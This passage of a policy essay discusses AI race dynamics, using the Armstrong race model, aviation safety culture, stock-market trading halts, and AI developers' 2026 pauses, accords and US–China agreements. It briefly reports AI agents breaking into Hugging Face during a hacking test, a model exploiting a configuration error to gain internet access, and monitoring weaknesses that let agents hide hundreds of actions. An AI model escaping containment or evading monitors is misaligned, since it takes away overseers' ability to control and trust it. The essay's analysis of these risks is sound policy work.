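In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the risk rises with more competitors and with more enmity between them. It also rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, which they call the curse of too much information. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. When every team knows where the others stand and the runner-up is close, the leader cuts its safety level to its lead divided by e, the level of enmity.

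Adding competitors can also reduce the risk. When teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than precautions, only weak teams skimp on precautions, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the probability of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

An enforced safety minimum would help every team in this model. If five teams with no information had to keep their safety level s at 0.9 or above, each would still win a fifth of the time, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.08 to 0.18. But a team that secretly lowered s to 0.65 would win about a third of the time and raise its own payoff to 0.21. So every team would have reason to sign the agreement, and to break it unless somebody checked.

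Inspectors who check precautions will also learn about capabilities, and in this model spreading that knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous. They could publish what they find about safety and keep the rest private. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report could be defended on these grounds.

Armstrong and colleagues' model covers a single race with one winner, so it fits AI developers better than hammer makers, who can share a market for decades. They suggest encouraging teams to merge. Mergers would reduce the competitive pressure but leave fewer people in control of AI, the outcome Davidson fears most.

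### When competition raises standards

Competition sometimes pushes standards up. Critch acknowledges this in his post, citing Hunt (2020) on aviation. Hunt emphasised that races to the top and to the middle have also happened, and that competition is likely to play out differently in different industries.

American airlines had no passenger deaths in 10 of the last 15 years, according to *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* in Issues in Science and Technology, which credits a century of learning from one another's accidents. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, agencies spent two years and an estimated $40 million searching for the fuselage. They found that the speed sensors had iced up and the autopilot had disengaged. Every airline that flew similar aircraft could use those findings.

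Airlines also learn from mistakes that harm nobody. *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (University of North Dakota, 2025) describes how anyone who works in American aviation can report a safety problem anonymously and without punishment, and how analysts pool the reports to look for patterns. It puts a passenger's risk of dying on an American airline at less than 1 in 98 million. Rival airlines have a reason to cooperate because a crash on one frightens passengers away from the others too.

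These practices suggest a limit to heavy fines, because a firm that faces a $5 million fine for an unchecked AI decision has a strong reason not to report one. Anonymous reporting would help regulators find out how often managers approve decisions without reading them. But airline safety depends mainly on customers avoiding unsafe airlines, and no customer avoids Hammer Co. because people have lost influence over its buying.

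Stock exchanges have solved a different part of the problem, which is getting competitors to stop at the same time. After the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by more than 22% on 19 October 1987, exchanges adopted circuit breakers, rules that halt all trading after a large fall. A trading firm loses nothing to its rivals during a halt because they have to stop too. The exchange enforces the halt by not matching orders, so nobody needs to inspect the firms.

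Trading halts work only if they cover every exchange. During the crash of 6 May 2010, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in many shares under its own rules, while other exchanges went on trading them. The following month, regulators began to introduce pauses that applied to a share on every American exchange. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, 15-minute halts stopped the whole market on four days. These rules limit automated trading only in emergencies, and the rest of the time the market still rewards speed.

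### What AI developers did in 2026

AI developers faced a similar choice in 2026, but no exchange could stop them all at once. In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for dangerous capabilities. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new version it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles the race model in which everyone's capability is known and the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. The change did not put Anthropic at a disadvantage to its rivals, and it removed a promise that could have been expensive to keep.

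The pauses came after AI agents had caused trouble. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

| Act | What the company gave up | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Some training of its latest models; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Two weeks |
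| Anthropic's summer pause | Higher-risk training tasks and outside tests of hacking skills | Several weeks |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but didn't announce it until 23 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) is the source for the length of the pause.

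These pauses set developers back slightly. If the length of task that models can do doubles every three months, as it roughly did between 2024 and 2026, a developer that made no progress for 11 days would end up about 8% behind on that measure. The actual setback was probably smaller, because staff could keep planning and writing code.

Each company stopped without waiting for the others, so competition doesn't prevent every act of restraint. But both were repairing their own failures. An escaped agent can damage the developer's systems and expose it to lawsuits, whereas the gradual loss of human influence does the developer almost no harm. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training once it was satisfied with the repairs, whatever its rivals were doing.

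Separately, METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

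Employees of AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to control its pace. Neither act by itself required a company to give anything up. Amodei also committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Evaluators take up staff time and may reveal something useful to rivals, but admitting them didn't slow development. METR found that in October Anthropic was still improving its models at about twice the earlier rate.

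On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). In the one-page document, they promise to maintain internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that follows up on problems. The accord creates no enforceable federal requirements, as IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* points out, and the government still has to rely on the companies' assurances. A company would therefore save money by skipping its audits and face no penalty.

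In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and so has an interest in stricter ones. Companies that choose and pay their own auditors will tend to prefer lenient ones, so competition among auditors could lower standards unless somebody accredits them.

The accord could still gain some force through the courts. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that never signed. If a judge treated independent audits as normal practice, a developer without them would be more likely to lose a negligence case. The White House was also considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

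None of these acts changes what Hammer Co. gains by delegating. They concern how developers build and contain their models, so they affect other firms only by delaying better models. A charge on delegated decisions or a duty to keep experienced staff would apply to the firms themselves, but the developers' promises include no such measure.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

States would need agreements of their own, because a government that restrains its firms may fear helping a rival. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

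Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account was less specific. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had proposed that the two countries work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

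By the American account, this goes further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But neither side can easily check whether the other complies. Satellites can photograph missile silos but can't show whether an officer considered a plan before approving it. The word "major" also excludes most of what armies have delegated so far, including the last few hundred metres of a drone's flight in Ukraine.

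The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Bessent said the military agreement would not affect the competition between the two countries. So far, neither country has made a concession that would slow it relative to the other.

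The United States has shown that a state can restrict access to AI. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so buyers have few ways around the restrictions, and Washington licenses which chips China may buy. Chinese organisations could still rent computing power in data centres abroad, and on 16 November the Commerce Department moved to limit that as well. The same controls could help to enforce a shared limit on training, since inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether managers read what they sign. At present Washington uses the controls to stay ahead of China, which adds to the rivalry that a shared limit would have to overcome.
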